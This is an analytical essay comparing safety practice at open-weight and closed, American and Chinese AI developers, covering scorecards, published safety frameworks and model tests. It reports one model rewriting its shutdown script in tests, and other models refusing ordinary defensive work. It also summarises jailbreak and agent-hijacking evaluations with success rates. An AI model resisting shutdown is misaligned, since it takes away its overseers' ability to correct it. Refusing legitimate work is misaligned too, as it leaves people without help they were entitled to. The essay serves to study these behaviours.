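Mistral came last and objected that the index penalises open-source efforts, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. It argued that businesses using open-weight models decide how to fine-tune and deploy them, and can build in the controls that suit their situation. It added that independent scrutiny of open models is a check on a handful of companies deciding in private what is safe for everyone.

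If Mistral is right, the index is a poor test of release strategy, because open-weight developers would score badly by definition. The indicators provide a rough check of Mistral's claim.

One indicator clearly counts against open weights. It covers whether a company prevents fine-tuning from removing a model's safeguards, and the institute's explanation treats a full release of weights as a danger unless the developer has added protection against tampering. Mistral, DeepSeek and Z.ai had no such protection for their flagship models. *TamperBench* found that no existing protection works reliably, so in practice an open-weight developer can't do well on this indicator.

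Another indicator, on privacy, partly favours openness because companies get credit for letting users run a powerful model on their own machines, which Anthropic does not allow. Both indicators are in the current-harms domain, and reviewers set their own weights, so the net effect is unknown.

A few others may indirectly favour companies that host their models, because these companies can see more of the incidents they are supposed to report and can watermark text more reliably than companies whose users run their own copies. But most of the 37 have little to do with release strategy. An open-weight developer can test for biological risk, publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and answer a survey just as easily as a closed one.

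If the reviewers had given Mistral a B- for current harms, the grade Anthropic received, its overall score would have risen by at most 0.5, to 0.83, because a B- is worth less than 3.0 points and the domain counts for a sixth of the total. Mistral would have passed DeepSeek and xAI but stayed behind Alibaba and Z.ai. Z.ai's result also shows that the domain's effect is limited, since Z.ai published its flagship's weights without protection against tampering and still scored 0.55 more than Mistral.

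Mistral is right that the index is biased, but the bias is too small to explain the company's position. Its point about businesses adding their own controls is partly valid for cooperative customers, because the index mostly grades developers and gives little credit for what customers build. But that wouldn't explain why Mistral hasn't published dangerous-capability evaluations, which would presumably help customers decide what controls to add.

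The index may disadvantage Chinese companies more than open ones. The information-sharing domain includes reporting to a process run by the G7, of which China is not a member, and several other indicators give credit for voluntary public commitments. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that such commitments are common in the United States, whereas Chinese companies often respond to draft rules and government standards. To reduce the problem, the institute gave reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation. If some bias remains, the index overstates $n$, and part of the 0.45 gap between Meta and Alibaba reflects different customs for documenting safety practice.

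Axios raises a separate concern that several panel members are prominent advocates of stronger action on AI risk. Such reviewers may mark companies down for dismissing extreme risks, as they did with Mistral. This could lower many scores, but it has no obvious connection to whether a company publishes its weights.

### An index where open developers come first

On a second scorecard, the five open-weight developers averaged higher than the eight closed ones. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the 2025 edition of an annual index from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), measures how much developers disclose about their models and business. It gave 13 companies one point for each of 100 indicators they satisfied. The open-weight developers also averaged higher in all three domains: the resources that go into a model, the model itself, and its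 use after release.

The five were IBM, AI21 Labs (an Israeli company), DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba. These classifications are from 2025 and differ from the ones above because the index treated Meta's and Alibaba's flagships as open and Mistral as closed.

Transparency scores vary widely among open-weight developers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives IBM 95, the highest score in the index's history, and AI21 66. Meta scored close to DeepSeek (32) and Alibaba (26), and the three average 30. Companies that publish weights therefore don't necessarily disclose much else.

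IBM is both American and open, so its score raises both groups' averages. The table shows the averages with and without IBM. These were recalculated from the published scores and group averages, so they could be off by a fraction of a point.

| Group | All 13 companies | Without IBM |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight | 50 | 39 |
| Closed | 35 | 35 |
| American | 43 | 37 |
| Non-American | 35 | 35 |

Removing IBM reduces the open developers' lead from about 15 points to about 4, and the American lead from about 8 points to 1 or 2. Most of the index's apparent support for either explanation therefore comes from IBM.

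Removing IBM, the best open developer, is somewhat unfair if Writer, the best closed one, stays in. Writer, an American company that sells closed models to businesses, scored in the low seventies. Without both companies, the closed average drops to just under 30, and the open developers lead by about 9 points. But removing IBM and AI21 while keeping Writer leaves only DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba in the open group, and their average of 30 is below the closed group's 35. Averages this sensitive to one or two companies are weak evidence. IBM, Writer and AI21 all sell mainly to businesses, which may explain their scores better than country or release strategy does.

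Part of the open developers' lead also comes from the release of the weights itself. One indicator is whether the company has published the model's weights, so every open developer gets a point that no closed developer can. Anyone who downloads a model can also work out its size and much of its architecture, so an open developer gives up little by disclosing them. Six of the eight closed developers scored nothing on the four indicators that cover such basic information. Together, these indicators could account for much of the 4-point lead that remains when IBM is excluded.

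The regional comparison is weak evidence for nationality too. American companies have a higher average score but also the two lowest scores, 14 each for xAI and the image company Midjourney. According to Stanford CRFM, the difference between regions comes from the domain that covers use after release, especially usage data, measurement of the model's impact, and accountability. A company can disclose these whether or not it publishes weights, so the pattern is at least consistent with an effect of local norms.

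Meta's fall in score is another reason for caution, because neither release strategy nor nationality explains it. Meta was American throughout and counted as an open developer in both 2023 and 2025. It had the highest score of any company in 2023, but by 2025 it was in the bottom two of the six companies that all three editions covered, having lost 29 points in the last year alone. The researchers made the indicators stricter in 2025, but Amazon, Anthropic and Google each lost only 2 to 6 points under the same changes.

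### Why the two indices disagree

Open-weight developers score badly in the safety index and well in the transparency index, partly because the indices measure different things. Of the transparency index's 100 indicators, 34 concern inputs such as data, computing power and energy, and only ten are in the groups on risks and measures against them. A company can score well by documenting its training data carefully, even if it does little testing for dangerous capabilities.

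Most of the disagreement between the two indexes, though, probably comes from the choice of companies. IBM and AI21 put the open group ahead in the transparency index, and neither is in the safety index. Wan and colleagues place Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba in a middle group. The four closed companies in that group, all American, average about 40, compared with 30 for the three open ones. So among developers of leading models, the transparency index also puts the closed American companies ahead, but as with the safety index, it is hard to tell why.

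Meta had an open flagship when this index scored it. Its score was close to DeepSeek's and about 8 points below the average of the closed American companies in the middle group, which fits release strategy better than nationality. By the time of the safety index, Meta had closed its flagship, and it scored well above every Chinese company. The two indices use different indicators, so comparing them can't establish whether Meta became more careful when it closed its models.

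Companies also score higher on both indices when they cooperate. Stanford's researchers collected the information themselves for Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI, because those companies didn't submit reports. Wan and colleagues found that companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher. Of the four non-American companies, only AI21 submitted one. A low score for a Chinese developer could therefore result from careless practice, reluctance to deal with an American university, or the lack of anyone assigned to respond.

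### Counting Chinese safety results

A disclosure count doesn't depend on the reviewers' judgments or on survey responses. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), relaying a Reuters report, describes a count by SemiAnalysis, a California research firm. SemiAnalysis checked 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found a published safety result that it could match to the specific model for 31 of them, or 3.6%. Only nine, or 1.1%, had such a result by the day of launch. It found no safety disclosure at all for 813.

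The companies may have tested many of these models privately, so the count measures disclosure rather than testing. It also gives every release equal weight. The nine companies averaged about 95 releases each in under six years, which must include many small models and minor variants. A missing safety report matters much less for a small, weak model than for a flagship. Developers that publish weights often offer the same model in several sizes, so counting releases may make them look worse than developers with a few hosted products.

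The nine companies include both open-weight and closed developers. If release strategy drives disclosure, ByteDance, whose flagship is closed, should have published results for a much larger share of its models than DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai. The 3.6% figure pools all nine companies, so it doesn't show whether ByteDance did.

The total does limit how well ByteDance could have done. If it had released an average number of models, about 95, and all 31 matched results were its own, only about a third of its releases would have had a matched result. The true share is almost certainly far lower, since the other eight companies probably published some of those results. A company can therefore keep its flagship closed and still disclose very little, as Alibaba's F for risk assessment also suggests.

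Without a matching count for American companies, the 3.6% figure can't show how much of the low disclosure is specific to Chinese companies. All five American flagships in the safety index had published evaluations, but comparing them with the 31 out of 857 would set flagships against everything a company has released. A fair American figure would also count every small Gemma and Llama model.

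## Who publishes safety frameworks, and do open-weight developers write different ones?

In a safety framework, a company makes commitments about models it has yet to build, whereas a published test result covers one model. Companies in at least five countries, including both open and closed developers, have published frameworks, so frameworks allow some comparisons that the scorecards did not.

METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve safety frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The common elements it lists include security for the model's weights, limits on how people can use a deployed model, and capability thresholds, which are abilities that would pose a severe risk unless the developer added new protections.

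Capability thresholds make sense for any developer, but the other two elements, protecting the weights from theft and limiting use, largely assume a closed model. Once anyone can download the weights, protecting them from theft serves no purpose and most limits on use no longer work. An open-weight developer that copied a closed developer's framework would therefore be making several promises it couldn't keep.

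### The published frameworks

The table gives dates, countries and release strategies for the twelve companies on METR's list, and adds DeepSeek, which published its policy on 3 December 2026. The last column shows each company's release strategy when its first framework appeared. Some have since changed strategy.

| Developer | Country | First framework | Release strategy at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
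| Anthropic | United States | September 2023 | Closed |
| OpenAI | United States | December 2023 | Closed |
| Google DeepMind | United States (parent company) | May 2024 | Mixed, with a closed flagship |
| Magic | United States | 2024 | Closed |
| Naver | South Korea | 2024 | Closed |
| Meta | United States | February 2025 | Open |
| G42 | United Arab Emirates | February 2025 | Open (Jais models) |
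| Cohere | Canada | February 2025 | Open, for non-commercial use |
| Microsoft | United States | February 2025 | Mixed: its own Phi models were open |
| Amazon | United States | February 2025 | Closed |
| xAI | United States | February 2025 (draft) | Mixed, with a closed flagship |
| Nvidia | United States | 2025 | Open |
| DeepSeek | China | December 2026 | Open |

The first five companies all had closed flagships. Open-weight developers followed in 2025, and the first Chinese company came almost two years after most of them. Some well-known open-weight developers outside China are missing, including IBM, Mistral, and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, which makes the Falcon models. (Laws now require some companies to put a framework in writing, so a company missing from METR's list may still have one.)

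Other Chinese companies took safety steps in late 2026. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Tencent published an 81-page system card, a document describing a model and its tests, for its Hy4 model. Tencent was the first major Chinese AI company to include independent evaluations of frontier risks in a system card. Z.ai carried out security reviews before releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 in stages, and Alibaba introduced new guardrails for its latest flagship. But each step applied to a particular model, and none commits the company to repeating it for the next one.

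### The Seoul pledge and the Chinese pledge

Six of the thirteen frameworks date from February 2025, mainly because of a deadline set at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there. Each promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable, to explain how it would stay below them, and to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds.

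Z.ai, then called Zhipu, was the only Chinese company among the sixteen. Nvidia and Magic joined later. Ten of the original sixteen appear on METR's list, and the table breaks them down by release strategy. This grouping is rough, since Mistral and Z.ai kept some models closed even in 2024.

| Original signers on METR's list | Mainly closed | Mainly open | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 6 of 7 | 1 of 2 | 7 of 9 |
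| Other countries | 1 of 2 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 7 |
| All | 7 of 9 | 3 of 7 | 10 of 16 |

Nationality and release strategy predict equally well which signers published a safety framework. Seven of nine American signers published one, compared with three of seven from elsewhere, and the figures for closed and open developers are the same. Too few signers were American and open, or foreign and closed, to separate the two explanations. Of the two mainly open American signers, Meta published a framework and IBM did not. Of the two mainly closed foreign signers, Naver published one and Samsung did not. The tie also breaks if Microsoft counts as open because of its Phi models. Six of eight closed developers and four of eight open ones would then have published, which makes release strategy look slightly weaker than nationality.

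Publishing a document was also the easiest part of the pledge to keep. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025) found a persistent gap between companies' frameworks and their practice. Its reviewers wrote that companies still lacked measurable thresholds, clear triggers for adding protections, and independent oversight. On that reading, ten signers published a framework as promised, but far fewer kept their promise to say precisely when a risk becomes intolerable.

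In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, signed their own safety commitments through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which has close links to a government research institute. They promised to set up safety teams, test models by attacking them before release, protect data and infrastructure, and be more open about their safety measures. Chinese models were improving quickly at the time. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that DeepSeek and Moonshot had just released reasoning models that competed with OpenAI's o1.

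The Chinese pledge didn't require companies to publish thresholds or a framework, so DeepSeek broke no promise by waiting until December 2026 to publish a framework. Z.ai had signed both the Chinese and Seoul pledges, and it missed the Seoul deadline.

It is harder to say who kept the Chinese pledge. Outsiders can't check the promise to test models, and the record on the promise of openness is poor. SemiAnalysis counted releases by Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai and found safety disclosures for very few of them, China Economic Review reported. But the count starts in 2021, so part of it predates the pledge.

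A newer Chinese pledge also leaves out publication. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) describes a convention on AI agents that twenty organisations, including Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei, launched in November 2026. The convention's eight measures cover security, user protection, technical compatibility and faster adoption by industry, but not publishing tests or thresholds.

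### DeepSeek's policy, step by step

DeepSeek's policy is the most useful of the thirteen for this question because DeepSeek wrote it specifically for a company that publishes weights. The public version, a twelve-page summary, covers four areas of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. According to *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛* (赵, 2026), DeepSeek defines loss of control broadly. It means that people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down a model, and it includes a model copying itself, deceiving people, seeking power, or resisting changes to its goals.

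In each area, DeepSeek's evaluators ask three questions in order:

1. What is the model able to do?
2. Does it tend to use that ability?
3. Can the safeguards available in this release channel reduce the risk to an acceptable level?

The second question matters because a model can be able to do something without being inclined to do it. 刘 (2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that DeepSeek distinguishes a model that can deceive people but shows no tendency to do so from one that does deceive them. V4 Pro's habit of rewriting its shutdown script in Concordia AI's tests is evidence about inclination.

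Release strategy matters for the third question because the answer can differ between two release channels for the same model. DeepSeek therefore approves the two channels separately and tests candidates for open release without guardrails. The test is sensible, but OpenAI went further with gpt-oss by fine-tuning the model for harm. If DeepSeek only switches off the filters, its test is fairly weak, because it would measure what a careless user gets and underestimate what a skilled attacker could get.

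DeepSeek then assigns the model a level in each area by comparing it with two reference points. One is the strongest open-weight model that anyone can currently download. The other is the group of leading models that people can use only through a controlled service. If $c$ is the candidate's capability in one area, $o$ is that of the best open model and $f$ is that of the leading closed models, the levels are

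$$\text{L1: } c < o \qquad\qquad \text{L2: } o \le c < f \qquad\qquad \text{L3: } c \ge f$$

At L1, DeepSeek may host the model and publish its weights once the model has passed the ordinary safety assessment.

At L2, DeepSeek must also carry out a red-line analysis, which examines how close the remaining risk comes to an outcome the company considers unacceptable. According to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), it must also apply its safeguards strictly and give priority to those that still work after release. It must complete the tests without guardrails, consider releasing the model in phases, and get explicit approval from its AI ethics committee.

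At L3, DeepSeek may publish the weights only if the red-line analysis shows a margin of safety and the company records it internally. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version of the model, or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

The ethics committee oversees the whole policy and must approve the publication of any model at L2 or above. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) reports that the committee must have at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. Members come from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. The committee can invite outside experts when needed.

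This gives the committee formal power but little independence. Several of its members will come from teams that want the model released, and DeepSeek's management presumably has influence over all of them. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek must keep the teams that evaluate safety separate from those that manage releases, which partly protects the committee's independence.

DeepSeek promises to publish a model card with each model, confirming that the assessment took place, summarising the results (including any from outside evaluators) and giving the reasons for release. It does not promise to publish the full analysis behind a margin of safety, so readers would have to trust DeepSeek's judgment of that margin for the most dangerous models.

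### One model through the levels

Suppose DeepSeek scores a new model from 0 to 100 in each area, with higher scores meaning more dangerous capability. The numbers below are invented, and DeepSeek's real comparisons rely on expert judgment without fixed numerical limits.

| Area of risk | Best open model | Leading closed models | New model | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 70 | 85 | 78 | L2 |
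| Chemical and biological harm | 60 | 75 | 52 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 65 | 72 | 74 | L3 |
| Loss of control | 50 | 66 | 48 | L1 |

The new model averages 63, well below the closed models' average of 74.5, so it would not stand out in an overall ranking. DeepSeek sets the levels separately for each area because a model can score below the leading models on average and still be the most dangerous in one area, as this one is in manipulation.

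DeepSeek first considers the hosted service. Filters catch most requests for mass-produced propaganda, and the company can close the accounts of users who keep trying. It judges the remaining risk acceptable and launches the model in its app.

Releasing the model openly is harder. For cyberattacks, DeepSeek has to do the red-line analysis, and it might retrain the model on less hacking material, a safeguard that would still work after people download the model. For manipulation, the analysis has to show a margin of safety without any filters. Suppose it can't, so DeepSeek keeps the weights private and trains the model further until its manipulation score falls to 68. The model would then be at L2 for manipulation, and the committee could approve publication.

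But DeepSeek could also have waited for other companies' models to improve. If the leading closed models had improved from 72 to 76 in manipulation, DeepSeek's original model would have dropped to L2 without any change to it. If another company had then published an open-weight model scoring 80 in both manipulation and cyberattacks, DeepSeek's model would have dropped to L1 in every category, and DeepSeek could have published it by the ordinary procedure.

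### Fixed thresholds

Closed developers have usually defined their thresholds by what a model can do, regardless of what other models can do. In version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, OpenAI counts a model as "High" in biology if it gives meaningful help to a novice with basic technical training who wants to create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI measures that help against the tools available in 2021, so new models from other companies don't make the threshold harder to reach.

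The consequences of crossing a threshold differ too. When an OpenAI model reaches High, the company has to put sufficient safeguards in place before deploying it. If the model is hosted, safeguards on the hosted service can be enough, so OpenAI can still sell access to it. DeepSeek can't rely on such safeguards for published weights, so its main decision at L3 is whether to publish the weights.

Neither type of threshold is always stricter. In the example above, the new model scored 52 for chemical and biological harm. If a score of 45 were enough to help a novice make a weapon, the model would exceed a fixed threshold but still be at L1 under DeepSeek's levels, because an open model scoring 60 was already available. DeepSeek's levels can be stricter when the whole field is weak. A harmless model that slightly beats the closed leaders would be at L3, though a red-line analysis should then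 show a comfortable margin and allow DeepSeek to publish it.

Closed models are also hard to measure. DeepSeek can usually test a competitor's model only through the competitor's API, with filters and refusals in place, while it tests its own model without filters. This would tend to make closed models look less capable than they are, and so place DeepSeek's models in L3 sooner. This error is cautious, at least for the decision about releasing weights.

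### The case for marginal risk, and the rising baseline

DeepSeek's levels rest on the idea of marginal risk. If an attacker can already download a model that is better at hacking, withholding a weaker one protects nobody from that attacker and denies hospitals, researchers and small businesses a free tool. DeepSeek also counts security benefits in favor of release, ChinaTechNews notes, because defenders can run an open model on their own machines and use it to build new safety tools.

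This argument works well for a single release but less well as a rule for a whole industry, because of the cumulative risk that Bengio and colleagues warned about. Suppose each new open model makes a successful attack 2% more likely than before. No company would see 2% as a reason to hold back, but after ten releases the risk is 22% higher, since $1.02^{10} \approx 1.22$, and after 35 it has doubled.

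DeepSeek's policy partly addresses this problem. A model at L1 is weaker than the best open model in that area, so publishing it can't raise the maximum. Only releases at L2 and L3 can, and both require a red-line analysis. If the red lines stay fixed, they limit how far DeepSeek's own releases can raise the baseline. According to 程, DeepSeek also records the marginal and cumulative contribution of each release when it estimates risk, which suggests that its staff know about the objection.

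L1 is the weaker point in DeepSeek's framework. If a less careful company publishes a model that is past one of DeepSeek's red lines, DeepSeek can publish any slightly weaker model without a red-line analysis. The general rule against releasing a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable would still apply, but at L1 staff don't have to examine the risk as closely. If several developers reason this way, the least careful one sets the baseline for all of them.

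Capability is also an incomplete measure of marginal risk. A model that is a little worse than the best open one would be at L1 in every area, but if it runs on an ordinary laptop, it could give many more people the same dangerous help. The same goes for a model that is much easier to fine-tune, or that works well in a language the stronger model handles badly.

Even with these problems, the policy is a clear improvement on releasing weights without testing. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* criticised the company over its earlier V3.2 model, arguing that developers need to find out whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold before they publish its weights. The article said V3.2 was probably too weak to be dangerous, but that DeepSeek should have tested it anyway. As a warning, it cited the image model Stable Diffusion 1.5, which had already been released when people discovered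 it could produce child sexual abuse material.

### Where the red lines come from

DeepSeek's levels show how a model compares with others, but a red line is supposed to mark what is too dangerous regardless of what others have done. For red lines, ChinaTechNews reports, DeepSeek refers to categories in version 2.0 of the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. Concordia AI wrote that framework with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute.

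The two organisations' first version, from July 2025, used red lines for risks that should make a developer suspend development or deployment, and yellow lines for early warning signs that call for stronger protections. Researchers at the Shanghai laboratory applied this approach to a broad assessment of frontier risks in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). The laboratory publishes the weights of its Intern models, so the rules it has written would also apply to itself.

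The use of a shared, public framework is encouraging, because a company that picks its own red lines can pick convenient ones. But Concordia AI both co-wrote the framework and carried out the paid assessment of V4 Pro that appeared about a week before the policy. Although few other organisations in China do this kind of work, it would be better if the people who help write the red lines weren't also the main ones checking models against them.

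The framework also illustrates how nationality can affect the content of a company's policy. A developer in Hangzhou can draw on red lines that Chinese institutions have written in Chinese with local regulators in mind. The framework's minimum of seven ethics committee members also seems to reflect Chinese rules, since the country's 2023 rules on ethics review in science set the same minimum.

### The American labs weaken their pause pledges

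While DeepSeek was moving towards a framework, the American companies that wrote the earliest ones were loosening theirs. In its 2023 framework, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Under the new version, it would delay development only if it believed both that it was leading the field and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic reasoned that if careful developers stopped and others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

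OpenAI had introduced a related exception in April 2025. If another company releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own requirements, provided it announces the reduction and first confirms that the risk has really changed. By the summer of 2026, Axios was describing a general retreat from safety pledges. The Future of Life Institute still ranked Anthropic first in that summer's index, partly for its "comparatively established safety framework", so the reviewers evidently didn't consider Anthropic's change disqualifying.

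These exceptions rest on marginal-risk arguments. Anthropic and OpenAI both reason that holding back does little good when a competitor goes ahead anyway, and DeepSeek treats a model at L1 as routine for the same reason. The fixed thresholds of closed developers and the relative ones of open developers therefore differ less sharply than they did in 2023. OpenAI's definition of High is still fixed, but its response to a model that reaches High now depends partly on its competitors.

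The wording of a pledge is also an imperfect guide to what companies do. 刘 reports that on 18 November 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had paused some internal training in order to meet its safety standards. Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model from November to January to gain time for safety work. Both companies slowed down after weakening or qualifying their promises. (A pause that a company chooses is less reliable than one it has promised, since it can end the pause whenever it likes.)

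DeepSeek's strictest commitment is to withhold a release. It hasn't promised to pause training, and its policy applies mainly to models that already exist. Focusing on release is reasonable for a company that loses the most control over a model when it publishes it, but it would do little about a model that became dangerous inside the company.

### Does country predict the date, and release strategy the content?

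Among open-weight developers, publication dates differ by country. Meta, G42, Cohere and Nvidia all had frameworks in 2025, while DeepSeek's came in December 2026. All five companies published weights, so release strategy can't explain the delay. Chinese companies that keep their flagship models closed don't seem to have been faster, since METR's list includes neither ByteDance nor Alibaba.

The difference by country is mostly between China and everywhere else. Companies in Canada, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates published frameworks at about the same time as the American companies, and they had the Seoul pledge in common. Signing the pledge helped but did not guarantee publication, since Z.ai, Mistral and IBM signed it without publishing frameworks. Chinese companies may also have had less reason to write their own policies. The Future of Life Institute said that China's binding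 rules on labelling and incident reporting, together with its voluntary national standards, gave companies there a stronger baseline on some indicators.

DeepSeek was Chinese and published its weights throughout, so neither fact alone explains why it acted in December 2026. But conditions in China had changed. In September, the national standards committee TC260, under the guidance of China's internet regulator, issued *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which made preventing loss of control one of its principles and warned about models that improve themselves. Officials then announced plans for AI legislation. These changes fit an explanation based on nationality, but DeepSeek's models had also become more capable, which gave the company more to address in a safety policy.

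The content of the frameworks supports release strategy as an explanation less clearly. Because DeepSeek publishes weights, its policy includes separate approvals, tests without filters, and a preference for safeguards that still work after a model is downloaded. OpenAI, an American and mostly closed developer, adopted a similar but tougher kind of test for gpt-oss. A company in either country that is preparing to publish weights has a practical reason to test what people will receive.

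But the other open-weight developers didn't all write frameworks like DeepSeek's. Meta's is the most similar, since Meta assesses whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, which also means comparing it with what already exists. Nvidia gives each model a risk score based on its capabilities, intended use and degree of autonomy. Cohere concentrates on harms that its business customers are likely to face. Nvidia's and Cohere's frameworks seem to reflect the companies' products at least as much as their release strategies.

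Country predicts fairly well when a developer publishes a framework, and release strategy predicts fairly well how the framework handles testing and release approval. Release strategy doesn't predict how frameworks handle thresholds, where Anthropic and OpenAI now use the same kind of argument as DeepSeek, or governance, where DeepSeek follows Chinese governance models. All of this is tentative because the table includes only one Chinese company.

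A framework from Alibaba would be the most informative addition because the company is Chinese and its flagship model is closed, but many of its other models are open. If Alibaba wrote fixed thresholds and hosted safeguards for the flagship and something like DeepSeek's levels for the rest, that would be good evidence that release strategy is the better explanation. If it applied DeepSeek's levels and the Shanghai red lines to all its models, nationality would look like the better explanation.

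## Do tests of the models themselves divide by release strategy or by country?

Frameworks and scorecards mostly provide evidence about companies, but evaluators can also test the models directly by asking them for help with something dangerous. Chinese open-weight models usually do worse on these tests than the best American closed models, but many of the comparisons are between an American model with its filters on and a Chinese model with none. The few comparisons that avoid this problem suggest that Chinese models refuse plain requests about as well as American ones, and that any national difference is mainly in how well they resist deliberate attacks.

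### Refusal tests and jailbreak tests

A refusal test sends a model plainly harmful requests and counts how many it declines. A jailbreak test sends similar requests but adds a technique for bypassing the model's safeguards. A model can do very well on one test and terribly on the other. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine of the research nonprofit FAR.AI found in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (2026) that Moonshot's model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. With a jailbreak, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests.

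Evaluators also have to decide what counts as a failure. For *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), a team led from Fudan University in Shanghai, tried 30 jailbreaks on each of 100 harmful requests. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave safe answers 54% of the time but withstood all 30 attacks on only six of the 100 requests. The 54% average is a reasonable guide to what someone gets by trying one jailbreak copied from the internet, but a patient attacker's results would be closer to the worst-case figure of six in 100.

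Refusing more isn't always better, since a model that refused everything would get a perfect score and be useless. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in involving OpenAI's models because the guardrails on leading American models blocked its requests. To try to account for this problem, the index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) also gives models credit for answering harmless requests.

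### Testing with and without filters

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, assessed GLM-5.2 in July 2026 (*Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, 2026). For the safeguard tests, CAISI reached the Claude and GPT models through hosted services, with the same filters the public gets. It downloaded the Chinese models from Hugging Face, ran them on its own servers and added no filters. CAISI warns that Z.ai's own API might have given different results, especially for safeguards.

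Suppose $t$ is the advantage an American model has because of better refusal training, and $h$ is the protection that its filters add. CAISI's comparison then measures

$$\text{gap} = t + h$$

and only $t$ reflects how carefully each company trained its model. Judging by Concordia AI's tests of DeepSeek's V4 Pro, filters alone could produce a substantial gap between two equally well-trained models.

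CAISI's choice makes sense for estimating danger, because an attacker can run GLM-5.2 without filters but not Claude. But it is a poor way to find out whether Z.ai takes less care than Anthropic.

### What GLM-5.2 refused

The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks that SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, set it in offensive cyber work and dual-use biology (biology useful for both medicine and weapons). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber benchmark on it.

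The Next Web doesn't specify whether SaferAI used Z.ai's hosted service or its own copy of the weights. On the hosted service, Z.ai could have filtered every request, so open weights could not by themselves explain the missing refusals. On a private copy, there would have been no filters, and Opus 4.7's refusals might partly reflect filters that GLM-5.2 lacked. But Z.ai could still have trained the model to decline these tasks before publishing it. Release strategy is at most a partial explanation in either case. (An open-weight developer may see less point in refusal training that anyone can remove, which would be an indirect effect of publishing.)

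CAISI's results show that GLM-5.2 has some refusal training. CAISI gave the model 30 cyber requests with an openly malicious purpose, then tried 30 public jailbreaks to find the one that worked best. Even with that jailbreak, GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests. But it never refused during ten tasks that involved building exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw in other software), each of which could run to 300 turns.

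The difference seems to depend on how the request is framed. GLM-5.2 declines when the user announces a crime and helps when similar work looks like a technical exercise. SaferAI's tasks were probably more like technical exercises, which would reconcile its zero with CAISI's results. Some real defensive work also looks like a technical exercise, so a developer that refuses all such requests turns away people like the investigators at Hugging Face.

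In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the American models, but less often than the other Chinese models. CAISI graded compliance and detail without checking accuracy, so a confident wrong answer counted against a model as much as a correct one.

GLM-5.2 also did well against agent hijacking, in which material that a model reads while working for a user tricks it into working for an attacker. CAISI tried 31 publicly available attacks and none succeeded. Attacks that CAISI's software kept refining needed more attempts against GLM-5.2 than against the other open-weight models, though fewer than against the American closed models. CAISI ran all the Chinese open-weight models as bare weights. Since country, release strategy and hosting were the same, the differences among these models must come from the companies or the models themselves.

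Tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had much the same limitation as CAISI's. The institute didn't use Z.ai's or DeepSeek's own services, so its results don't show how well either company guards them. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that safeguards hardly interfered with the institute's cyber tests on GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro. V4 Pro occasionally refused, but the testers easily got around the refusals.

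The newer GLM-5.3 has a worse reputation, partly because of research by Anthropic, which sells a rival product. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. This comparison counts Claude's hosted safeguards in its favour, but a rate of 64% or more leaves little doubt that GLM-5.3's protection was weak.

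### Chinese models on their developers' own services

*Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) tested V4 Pro in May through DeepSeek's official API, which avoided the problem of missing filters. The model refused every direct request, but three jailbreaks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time on requests about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so its answers were still useful.

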